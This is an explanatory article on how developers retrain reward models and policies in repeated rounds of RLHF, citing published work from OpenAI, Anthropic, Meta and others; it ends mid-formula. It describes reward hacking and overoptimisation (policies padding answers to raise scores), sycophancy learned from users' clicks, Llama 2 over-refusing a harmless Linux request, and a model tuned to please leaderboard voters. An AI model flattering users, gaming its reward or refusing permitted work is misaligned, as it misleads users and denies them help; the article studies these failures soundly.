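# Retraining reward models on curated data and live user prompts: how deployed language models are improved round by round

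## Reward models, reinforcement learning and the outer loop

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developer first trains to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to answer questions well. The developer instills that tendency through further training, called post-training. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developer then trains the language model, now called the policy, with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The reward model's score serves as the reward, so the policy shifts toward answers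 that score well.

Developers of widely used products run RLHF repeatedly, although introductions usually present it as a pipeline that runs once. They release a model, watch what people do with it, gather new requests and judgements, train a new reward model and train the policy again. Lambert and Calandra (2023) called this cycle the outer loop of RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Developers repeat it mostly because of what a reward model can and cannot measure.

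### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe in three phases. First, a developer fine-tunes the language model on good example answers. Next, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, human labellers choose between them, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the developer trains the language model further with reinforcement learning. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 example answers, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook continually revised since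 2025.

Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the label is only relative. Lambert points out that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the chosen one is just less bad.

To turn comparisons into a score, most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y on prompt x. The probability that a person prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂ is then

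P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. Training lowers the average, over all pairs in the dataset, of the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

When the chosen answer leads by three points, the loss is about 0.05. At a tie it is 0.69, and when the chosen answer trails by three points it is about 3.05, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly change it most. Lambert also gives an equivalent form, log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)). Lambert and Calandra's preprint has the two scores in the exponent the wrong way round. Minimising that version would produce a reward model that favours rejected answers.

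A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the whole answer. Lambert and Calandra put the usual ceiling at 60 to 75% agreement with human choices on comparisons the model did not see in training. Nobody expects 100%, since people disagree with one another, but Lambert and Calandra list as unknown how much of the shortfall comes from that disagreement and how much from model error.

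### Training the policy against the score

In the reinforcement learning phase the policy receives a prompt and writes a complete answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for years usually one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is the inner loop, and the reward model stays fixed throughout. The objective has two terms:

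maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second, the KL penalty, is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy π has moved from a reference model π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model that the run started from. For a single answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the policy's probability of giving that answer divided by the reference model's. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference to write some answer, and β is 0.1, that answer loses 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points of reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

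Some developers replace or supplement this phase with other methods. In rejection sampling, the policy generates several answers and is then trained on the one the reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods can be used in an outer loop because both still depend on someone's judgement of which answer is better.

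### What the score does not measure

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gives 5.0 and 4.0 to two sonnets written for one prompt, and 1.5 and −0.5 to two explanations of a tax form written for another. Adding 10 to both sonnet scores would not change the loss. The data therefore determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so the weaker sonnet's higher score does not establish that it is a better piece of work than the stronger tax explanation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device".

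Adding a constant to every score on one prompt does no harm in the inner loop because it leaves the best policy unchanged, as Rafailov and colleagues proved. The policy that maximises the objective above gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). Adding the constant multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalised to sum to one.

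The standard Bradley–Terry loss doesn't train reward models to make scores comparable between prompts, which is a problem when someone uses raw scores to pick, for instance, the best thousand conversations out of a million for the next training set. Raw scores can still help with such a selection. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six open reward models score a pool of answers to 378 prompts and kept the top 30% by raw score. The kept answers had average human helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted from each score the average score of separate reference answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change the ranking within any prompt. This made the selection worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the subtracted averages carried information about which prompts had good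 answers. In a related experiment, a reward model that they trained to match each prompt's average rating selected answers 0.18 points better than one they trained with Bradley–Terry.

Comparing scores from successive reward models is riskier still, because each new model has its own offsets and the spread of its scores depends on how consistent its labels were. Researchers correct for this before comparing scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) standardised their reward models' scores. If a product team sees an average reward of 4.2 in March and 5.0 in June, from two different reward models, it can't tell from those scores whether its chatbot improved. It needs one judge, human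 or machine, to compare both policies' answers to the same prompts.

### Overoptimisation and objective mismatch

A rising score can mislead even within one run on one set of prompts. The reward model was trained on answers from an earlier policy, and as reinforcement learning proceeds, the policy's answers become unlike anything in that training data. If the reward model scores some of these answers too highly, training reinforces them just as it reinforces real improvements. This leads to overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality stalls and then falls. A related term, reward hacking, covers any behaviour that raises the measured reward in a way the developer did not want.

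Gao and colleagues measured the effect. Human judgements in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. On these they trained smaller proxy reward models, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked with the gold model how good the answers really were. The gold score rose, peaked and declined while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning the curve fitted a simple formula,

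gold score = d · (a − b · log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. At short distances the first term dominates and optimisation helps. Further out the logarithm wins, and the curve turns down beyond d = e^(a/b − 1). More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

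In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. The experiment also could not capture the gap between what labellers mark as better and what people actually want, because the gold model was itself a network. They name this as the main limitation of their work.

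An overoptimised policy scores better on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of what it is meant to capture. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Long, confident answers are a standard symptom of overoptimisation. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model can learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then pad its answers.

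Lambert and Calandra treat this as part of a wider problem they call objective mismatch. Training a chatbot involves a reward model, a policy and a set of evaluations, and engineers optimise each by its own measure while assuming that the measures move together. But a reward model that is more accurate on held-out comparisons is not necessarily a better target for reinforcement learning. A policy whose reward rises smoothly during training may not do better on tests, and the tests may have little to do with what users ask for. One of their examples is Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), apparently because of the word "kill". Every component could score well on its own measure while the model made this mistake. Schulman (2023), in *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, similarly described RLHF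 as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

### One round of the outer loop

The outer loop is a response to both problems. Lambert and Calandra, who give it only a diagram and a short passage, describe it as training the next reward model with user data so that reinforcement learning improves the policy in the areas users care about. It forms a second feedback loop around the first. They cite Schulman for its use on ChatGPT to reduce evasive and verbose answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all running repeated rounds before 2024.

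The refusal about the Linux process illustrates one round. After the developer deploys a policy, staff monitor the traffic through complaints, ratings, sampled conversations and automatic classifiers. They notice that the model refuses harmless requests containing violent-sounding words. The fault had got through testing because no test set contained many such requests.

The developer then selects prompts. Some are messages from the logs, with their conversation history, filtered for privacy and chosen so that the new weakness is well represented. Others are curated, meaning that the developer writes or commissions them. These might include requests that are actually dangerous, so that the next reward model does not simply learn to favour compliance. The current policy generates two or more answers to each prompt, and somebody judges them. Preference data are on-policy when the answers come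 from the model being trained. Lambert reports that on-policy data work better than comparisons of other models' answers, although he adds that the public evidence for this is thin.

Judgements from paid annotators take time. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor might cost around $500,000 and run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer uses the first batches largely for calibration and discards much of them.

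Once the new pairs are collected, the developer retrains the reward model. Wolf and colleagues, who wrote the procedure out as an algorithm, point out that repeating it means deciding whether to train on all the preference data so far or only the latest batch, and whether to combine the new reward model with its predecessors. The developer also has to decide whether to retrain the policy from the original fine-tuned model or from the previous round's policy. Starting from the previous policy saves work but carries forward any flaws it had learned. Wolf and colleagues' algorithm draws prompts from the same fixed set in every iteration, whereas users of a deployed product send new ones, some of them only because of how the last model behaved.

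The developer then evaluates the candidate. Its reward is poor evidence of its quality, for the reasons above. Annotators can compare its answers with those of the model now in service, and the developer can use test sets to check for lost abilities and run an A/B test that gives the new version to a small, random share of users. If the refusals have gone and nothing else has got worse, the developer releases the candidate and the next round begins.

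Gao and colleagues estimated the gain from such repetition under idealised conditions. If a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh reward model for each, their formula predicts a gain of b · d · log k over a single run, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that a and b stay constant and that the distances simply add up, and they expected it to fail once the stages become very short. It also covers only the error that comes from straying outside the training data, and extra rounds do not reduce the loss caused by random noise in the reward model.

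Post-training has since expanded beyond this core. Lambert writes that leading models in 2026 go through many rounds, and that developers use preference-based reward models alongside rewards from automatic checks of mathematics and code, and methods that train several specialist models and distil them into one. Automatic checks remove the need to model human preferences, but only where an answer is checkably right or wrong. Assessing tone, judgement, helpfulness and when to refuse still requires someone's opinion.

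### Whose judgement enters the reward model

"We train on user data" can mean that a developer takes only users' prompts and pays annotators to judge answers to them. It can also mean that the developer treats users' own reactions as the judgements. These reactions, called user signals, include a thumbs-up, an emoji, a regenerated answer or an accepted edit.

In an invented example, Maria gives a chatbot a savings plan, says it will let her retire at 52, and asks whether her sums are right. The chatbot replies that the plan ignores inflation and that the money would run out when she is 71. Maria clicks thumbs-down and asks for another answer. This time the chatbot congratulates her on her discipline and confirms the arithmetic without mentioning inflation, and she clicks thumbs-up.

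If the developer uses only Maria's prompt and ignores her clicks, the current policy writes two new answers, which we assume resemble the two she saw. An annotator whose guidelines put accuracy ahead of tone picks the warning about inflation, so the loss for this pair is −log σ(r_warning − r_congratulation). If the developer instead treats her reactions as the judgement, the loss is −log σ(r_congratulation − r_warning). The two losses push the reward model in opposite directions, even though the prompt is the same and the answers are nearly the same. One pair has little effect, but if enough people react as Maria did, the reward model will learn to score reassurance highly. The policy trained against it will then drift toward sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

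Sometimes the user is a better judge than the annotator, though. Maria's plan may rest on a pension that rises with prices, in which case the warning was mistaken and only she could have known. A programmer who accepts an edit has often run the code, which an annotator may never do. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by Schulman, about whether the person who wrote the prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

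As a middle option, a developer can use Maria's thumbs-down only to send the conversation to an annotator. Her reaction then affects which questions the reward model is trained on, but the annotator judges the answers. A thumbs-up on a single answer is not a preference pair, so the Bradley–Terry loss does not apply and the developer needs another method, such as a classifier that predicts whether a user will click thumbs-up. It can be hard to tell from outside how a developer uses feedback. When an application asks which of two answers is better, the developer may train on the choice or only use it to compare models.

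User signals are attractive because they are plentiful. In *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the early days of ChatGPT, Lambert ranked paid judgements highest in quality, followed by ordinary interaction with a product and then slower changes in users' behaviour. He observed that the order is reversed for quantity.

Both kinds of user data separate the outer loop from training once, which can go ahead before a product has any users.

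| | Training once | Outer loop |
|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | A set the developer writes, buys or samples before training | Curated prompts plus recent user prompts, renewed each round |
| Match between reward model and current policy | Close at the start, then worse as the policy moves away | Closer again after each retraining, then worse during each run |
| Stopping point | When quality on held-out prompts levels off or the policy has moved too far | The same for each run; the cycle as a whole has no built-in end |
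| Evaluation | Test sets and human comparisons before release | The same, plus comparison with the model in service and evidence from live use |
| Who can influence the result | The developer and its annotators | Also users, through their prompts and, if the developer counts them, their reactions |

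## What developers have published about repeated rounds of RLHF

Much of what outsiders know about the outer loop comes from papers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published in 2022 and 2023. None of these papers covers the whole loop, and the models they describe are long obsolete. OpenAI trained on its customers' prompts but had completed little more than one round. Meta's Llama team and Anthropic collected new judgements every week, but from paid annotators instead of users. A separate group at Meta released a public chatbot and trained on people's reactions to it, but without reinforcement learning.

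### Where the prompts came from

OpenAI is one of the few developers to have published how many curated and user prompts went into each stage of training, which it did for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that annotators had to write the first prompts. OpenAI's existing model, GPT-3, continued whatever text it received, so customers seldom sent it plain instructions. Some of the annotators' prompts were arbitrary tasks, some included several worked examples, and some were based on uses that customers had named when applying for access.

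OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on human-written answers and offered it in the Playground, a web page for trying out models. The text people entered there became the main source of prompts for the next version. OpenAI did not use prompts from customers' live applications, because consent was easier to obtain in the Playground, where users saw a notice that their prompts could be used to train future models.

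They then removed duplicates, which they identified by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. This would catch a template that one company had submitted hundreds of times with a different product name at the end. They kept at most 200 prompts per user (the paper's appendix says roughly 200 per organisation) and filtered personally identifiable information out of the training set. They also put all of each customer's prompts in either the training data or the test data, so the tests measured performance for new customers.

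The training prompts divided as follows:

| Training stage | Written by annotators | From customers | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The first row overstates the variety of the curated prompts, since the researchers turned one instruction into several training examples by swapping its worked examples. The reward model's 20:80 mixture is more reliable. Annotators ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, but the loss averages over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with 36 counted no more than a prompt with six. In the reinforcement learning stage, customers contributed about six prompts on average, which implies about 5,200 customers. A customer who reached the cap on prompts per customer would have supplied only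 0.6% of the total.

About 40 contractors judged the answers to customers' questions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor who sees only the prompt may misread what the customer wanted. They also tested whether the reward model had merely learned the quirks of particular contractors. It correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were in its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other contractors 69.6% of the time. The difference is small, but the test didn't measure whether the customers would have agreed with either group.

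The paper also has some evidence that training data should resemble real use. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large public collections of language-processing tasks, and compared the resulting models with GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's example answers. On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the FLAN model's answers only 30% of the time and the T0 model's only 27%. Public collections favour tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But annotators had written 89% of the prompts used to train the preferred model, so the comparison does not show how much customers' prompts helped. Curated prompts that imitate real use may do nearly as well.

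Neither of the two projects that ran the most rounds used customer prompts for its comparisons. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe work at Anthropic in which crowdworkers hired through the online marketplaces MTurk and Upwork talked with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Early on, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of the data. For *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) had annotators write a prompt and then pick the better of two answers, and they state that they used no Meta user data.

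In both projects, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answers, which InstructGPT's procedure did not allow. But someone paid to ask for help with a wedding speech may not be giving one, so bad advice would not hurt them. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. On a sample of comparisons, the crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

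### Why each round needed new comparisons

Anthropic's first dataset held 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between answers from a model that had not yet had any RLHF. Few of the answers were very good. A reward model could learn from this data to tell a poor answer from a passable one, but the data had few examples that showed the difference between a good answer and an excellent one, which is the range that reinforcement learning pushes the policy into.

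Bai and colleagues tested how far they could trust their reward models' scores. They split their data in half, trained a reward model on each half, trained a policy against one of the two and scored its answers with both. The reward models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other.

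To fix this, they collected comparisons of better answers. They first used rejection sampling, usually keeping the best of 16 answers, and gathered another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons. Then they began what they called iterated online RLHF, in which they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers talk to it, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They updated the models roughly once a week for about five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. These added evidence about helpfulness but not safety, because crowdworkers provoked no harmful answers from the online models for the dataset.

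The last reward model, trained on all the data, picked the preferred answer in 74% of held-out comparisons from the first dataset, 70% from the rejection-sampling dataset and 67% from the online one. Accuracy fell because the later comparisons were harder, since two good answers are harder to rank than a good one and a bad one. A developer who judges each round by accuracy on its newest data may therefore see the number fall while the product improves. Similarly, Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs in which they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7%, little better than chance, of those in which they thought the difference negligible or were unsure.

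Touvron and colleagues collected new preference data before each version of Llama 2's chat model because every improvement changed the kind of answers the model wrote, which could quickly make the reward model less accurate. Annotators compared answers from the latest models in weekly batches, for a total of about 1.4 million comparisons. Touvron and colleagues based their reasoning on earlier research and did not test it by training a version of Llama 2 without the new data.

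### What carries over from one round to the next

Anthropic kept all its old comparisons and trained new models each round instead of continuing to train the previous ones. It also had to keep the new data varied, because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers more alike. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting crowdworkers talk to several models at once, from different rounds and different points in training. This also let them directly compare old and new models.

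Meta also kept its old comparisons and mixed in public preference datasets that it had used to get the reward models started. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. About a tenth of the safety model's training mixture was helpfulness data, which improved the model's accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe.

Meta was less careful at first with the policy's own training data, which led to the best-documented regression in these papers. It trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, using only rejection sampling up to RLHF-V4 and then adding PPO. For RLHF-V3, the team selected answers only from those that RLHF-V2 had written. RLHF-V3 was better overall but worse at writing rhyming poems.

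Touvron and colleagues trained each version from the base model, so it could learn earlier versions' skills only from the selected answers. If the second version rhymed a little worse than the first, even its best poems would still be worse, and the third version would learn from those. The team fixed the problem by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the pool. They describe the improvement as considerable but give no figures. They found the problem by reading the model's poems, so other skills that nobody checked could have declined unnoticed.

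*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how researchers outside the chatbot business used much the same cycle to train an agent that follows spoken or written requests in a simulated world. To test repeated training, they had people ask the agent to build towers, collected 55,000 episodes, trained a reward model on people's feedback and used it to train a new agent. They then repeated the process once, adding the new feedback to the old. They present this as a proof of concept and leave open how best to alternate between training and collecting data.

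### Whether repetition helped

Anthropic's crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from iterated online training to earlier ones trained on the first two datasets. But the online policies also used about 20% more data and better training settings, and either could explain the preference. So Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment, which is the strongest evidence in any of these papers that the source of the comparison data matters.

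They trained two policies for helpfulness with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons in the first dataset and the other on the same total, with about 15,000 from each of the three datasets. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the second policy, so the quantity of data cannot explain the gain.

The experiment still doesn't show how much the weekly updates contributed. A third of the winning mixture came from rejection sampling, which requires an existing reward model but no repeated retraining of the policy. The reinforcement learning prompts also differed, because the researchers drew them from each policy's own dataset. The crowdworkers changed during the project too, and Bai and colleagues think worker quality probably improved, which would have made the later labels better regardless of which model wrote the answers. A more direct test would have compared a mixture of the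 first two datasets with an equally large mixture of all three.

The same team found that the reward model predicted the size of the improvement poorly. A one-point lead in its scores should correspond to a lead of 174 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. The ratings crowdworkers gave the online policies during training did not match these predictions.

Meta's results depended heavily on the judge. The Llama 2 team chose among candidates for each version by looking first at scores from its latest reward models, which was quick and cheap, and saved human evaluation for major versions. By those scores, Llama 2 overtook ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety after the third version. When GPT-4 was the judge, the lead shrank, although the final version still won more than 60% of comparisons. Human raters used a different and larger set of about 4,000 helpfulness prompts,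 with no coding or reasoning prompts, and rated the two almost equal. The largest Llama 2 model won 36% of the time, tied 31.5% and so lost 32.5%.

Touvron and colleagues knew that a reward model might give too high a score to a policy trained to maximise that score. To check for this, they trained another reward model on a broad range of public data and watched for the two sets of scores to diverge. They saw no divergence, and suggest that the repeated updates may have prevented it. That is consistent with the theory of overoptimisation, but they had no single-round model to compare with. They also had a safeguard against the model getting worse that took little extra work. In each new batch, annotators compared answers from the new model with answers from its predecessor, so the data collected for the next round also tested the new model on new prompts.

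### A chatbot trained on the public's reactions

In August 2022, Meta opened a research chatbot to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, argue that paid annotators cannot replace real users because their instructions determine what they talk about. Visitors to the BlenderBot website could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. They agreed to terms that allowed Meta to release conversations for research, but could untick a box to exclude a conversation. According to a footnote, training would take place in large successive batches, although the title describes an agent that "continually learns".

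The team expected some users to give misleading feedback on purpose, so it tested filters on simulated data. When half the data came from such users, ordinary training produced a model with a 31% error rate. Filters that considered each user's whole record as well as the individual message cut this to 12%. When no users were deliberately misleading, the same filters raised the error rate only from 4% to 5%.

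In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months after the bot's public launch. About 30% of participants sent toxic messages or tried to provoke the bot, partly because of the publicity around the launch. A small trial beforehand had attracted much less abuse, but after the press covered the bot, many visitors wanted to talk about divisive politics, Facebook and Meta's chief executive.

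Users' reactions were useful but noisy. Crowdworkers who judged some of the same messages rated 90% of the liked messages as good, compared with 83% of those without feedback. They also judged 53% of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical to be good. A reward model trained on 94,428 user reactions was right 80.7% of the time, while one trained on 22,928 crowdworker labels was right 88.8% of the time. Training on both sources, after the researchers removed unreliable users, gave 89.2%.

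A quarter as many paid labels produced a better reward model, and the users' reactions added almost nothing to it. But the test counted a prediction as right when it matched the unanimous verdict of three crowdworkers, so a reward model that perfectly predicted what users liked would have lost points wherever users and crowdworkers disagreed. The test therefore measured how well users' clicks predict annotators' opinions, not how well the clicks reflect what users want.

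In experiments with a smaller version of the bot, training directly on the users' clicks brought no significant gain. Training a reward model on the clicks first, then using it to label every message the bot had sent, including the great majority that nobody had rated, worked much better. A reward model trained on crowdworker labels as well as clicks worked better still. The researchers then trained the bot to make the good messages more likely and the bad ones less likely, using a method called the Cringe loss instead of reinforcement learning.

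They ran three iterations of this on the full-sized bot and called the result BlenderBot 3x. On 213 harmless conversations from the deployment, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original bot's responses as good, compared with 88.7% after the first iteration, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. When the team put the new bot on the public website, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12% for the original bot, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, down from 1.63%, over 957 conversations in total. Users' reactions thus improved along with the crowdworkers' ratings, although there were so few clicks that the fall in thumbs-down reactions could easily be chance. All three iterations used conversations with the original bot, so they made up a single round of the outer loop.

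The deployment also exposed failures in BlenderBot's safety filter that curated test sets had not revealed. The original filter scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four standard test sets, but only 51 on the public's conversations. After retraining on annotated examples from the deployment, it scored 98. Xu and colleagues point out that the comparison puts the original filter at a disadvantage because it was running during the deployment. The unsafe messages that reached users were by definition those it had missed.

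### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI published no comparable paper on ChatGPT. The usual evidence that it used repeated rounds of RLHF to reduce ChatGPT's evasive and verbose answers is a 2023 conference talk by Schulman, then at OpenAI, which Lambert and Calandra cite. The talk's published abstract does not mention ChatGPT, so the written evidence is second-hand.

Soon after the talk, Lambert gave a fuller account in Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*. He reports that Schulman presented PPO as the inner loop and human data collection as the outer loop. One example was a policy that starts to repeat itself because the reward model scores repetition highly. People comparing its answers will probably reject the repetitive ones, and the next reward model will learn from their choices. Lambert remarks that many papers had hinted at this kind of repair, but that hearing it from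 OpenAI seemed new. His account supports the claim that OpenAI used the method, but it contains no measurement of how much less evasive or verbose ChatGPT became and doesn't separate users' contributions from annotators'.

Schulman also distinguished three sources of error, which Lambert lists in *Lecture 9* of his post-training course. A reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences exactly, it may overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy may train too hard against it. New comparisons help most with overfitting, and a fresh reward model gives some relief when the policy has trained too hard against the old one, but neither does much for a reward model that can't represent preferences exactly.

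OpenAI was more specific in 2025, but only after an update to its GPT-4o model had visibly failed and the company had withdrawn it. It disclosed that one of the rewards had come from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### What the papers leave out

Developers have commercial reasons not to publish their data. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), which tries to give open-source developers a recipe for repeated RLHF, notes that they did not have full access to the data, models and training details behind Anthropic's and Meta's results. However, Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness comparisons, and Meta released the BlenderBot conversations and feedback of users who had agreed to share them.

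Controlled comparisons are scarce because each one requires training a large model a second time for no commercial benefit. Bai and colleagues ran one to test repeated data collection. The Llama 2 team reported five successive versions, but the data, the training method and the pool of answers all changed between them, so the steady improvement cannot be attributed to any one of these changes.

These papers also come from projects that produced a model worth announcing. If a company found that a third round had made its chatbot worse and went back to the second version, it would have little reason to write about it. The rhyming problem is known only because the team solved it. We therefore can't tell from the published record how often a round fails.

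Developers sometimes reveal the candidates they rejected. Lambert mentions that the team behind Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, passed over versions that scored highest when a language model judged their conversation, and released one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning. He also describes how, in April 2025, Meta advertised second place for its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between models' answers, using a different version from the one it released. The advertised version was experimental and had been tuned to please those voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The released model ranked far lower when the site later added it.

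## Theory of training on data the deployed model helped to produce

None of these projects published results from more than a handful of rounds, so their papers can't show where repeated retraining leads in the long run. Mathematical models can predict this if their assumptions hold.

### What a mixed loss rewards

A developer who trains one reward model on both curated and user judgements minimises a weighted loss,

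L = λ · L_curated + (1 − λ) · L_user,

where each term is the average Bradley–Terry loss on one source and λ is the weight on curated data.

As an invented example, suppose every pair contains a flattering answer and a plain one, and the reward model can detect only flattery. It scores the flattering answer w points higher. Annotators prefer the flattering answer in 30% of curated pairs, and users prefer it in 80% of theirs. With weight λ on curated pairs and 1 − λ on user pairs, the flattering answer wins a share p = 0.3λ + 0.8(1 − λ) of the comparisons, and the loss is −p log σ(w) − (1 − p) log σ(−w). The loss is lowest when σ(w) = p, so the learned weight is the log-odds of p, w = log(p / (1 − p)).

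| Weight on curated data (λ) | Share won by flattery (p) | Learned weight (w) | How often the trained policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30% | −0.85 | under 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 55% | +0.20 | 88% |
| 0 | 80% | +1.39 | over 99.9% |

Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.5 turns a penalty on flattery into a reward for it. The last column assumes a reference model that flatters half the time, a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and an inner loop that finds the best policy. Because that policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), scoring flattery only 0.20 points higher multiplies its odds by about seven.

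The mixture can change without anyone deciding to change it. If a developer counts all pairs equally and has 70,000 curated pairs and 30,000 from users, λ is 0.7. If the product grows and the next round has the same curated pairs but 70,000 from users, λ falls to 0.5. A developer can also shift the weights by adding a new reward, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update it withdrew.

The reversal happens only if the two groups disagree about whether flattery is better. If users preferred flattery in only 45% of pairs, no mixture would reward it. A real reward model also takes the prompt as input, so if users' prompts look different from curated ones, it could learn to reward flattery on users' prompts and penalise it on curated ones. That would make λ matter less, but it would hardly help, since nearly all the prompts a deployed chatbot receives come from users.

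### When the model changes its own data

The example treats users' 80% as a constant. But people who have spent months with a flattering chatbot may come to expect flattery, and those who dislike it may leave. In either case, the deployed model has changed the data for the next round.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of such situations. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data that its predecessor produced:

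θ_next = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ_current).

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model would have a lower loss, with each model's loss measured on the data that model would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that retraining can settle on a model that is not optimal. Each coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1, and the model predicts that heads has probability ½ + θx. The true probability is ½ + 0.2x + 0.2θx (the numbers are ours), so the prediction changes the coin's bias. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predicted and true probabilities are equal. The average squared error is 0.188 there, but it is lowest at θ = ⅓, where it is 0.183. The predictions at θ = ⅓ are slightly off, but the larger θ makes the coins more biased and therefore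 easier to predict.

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and they develop methods for seeking the optimum directly. This makes sense when the loss measures something the developer should reduce. But if the model is predicting people's preferences, the optimum may involve making people more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point when

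s · m / c < 1.

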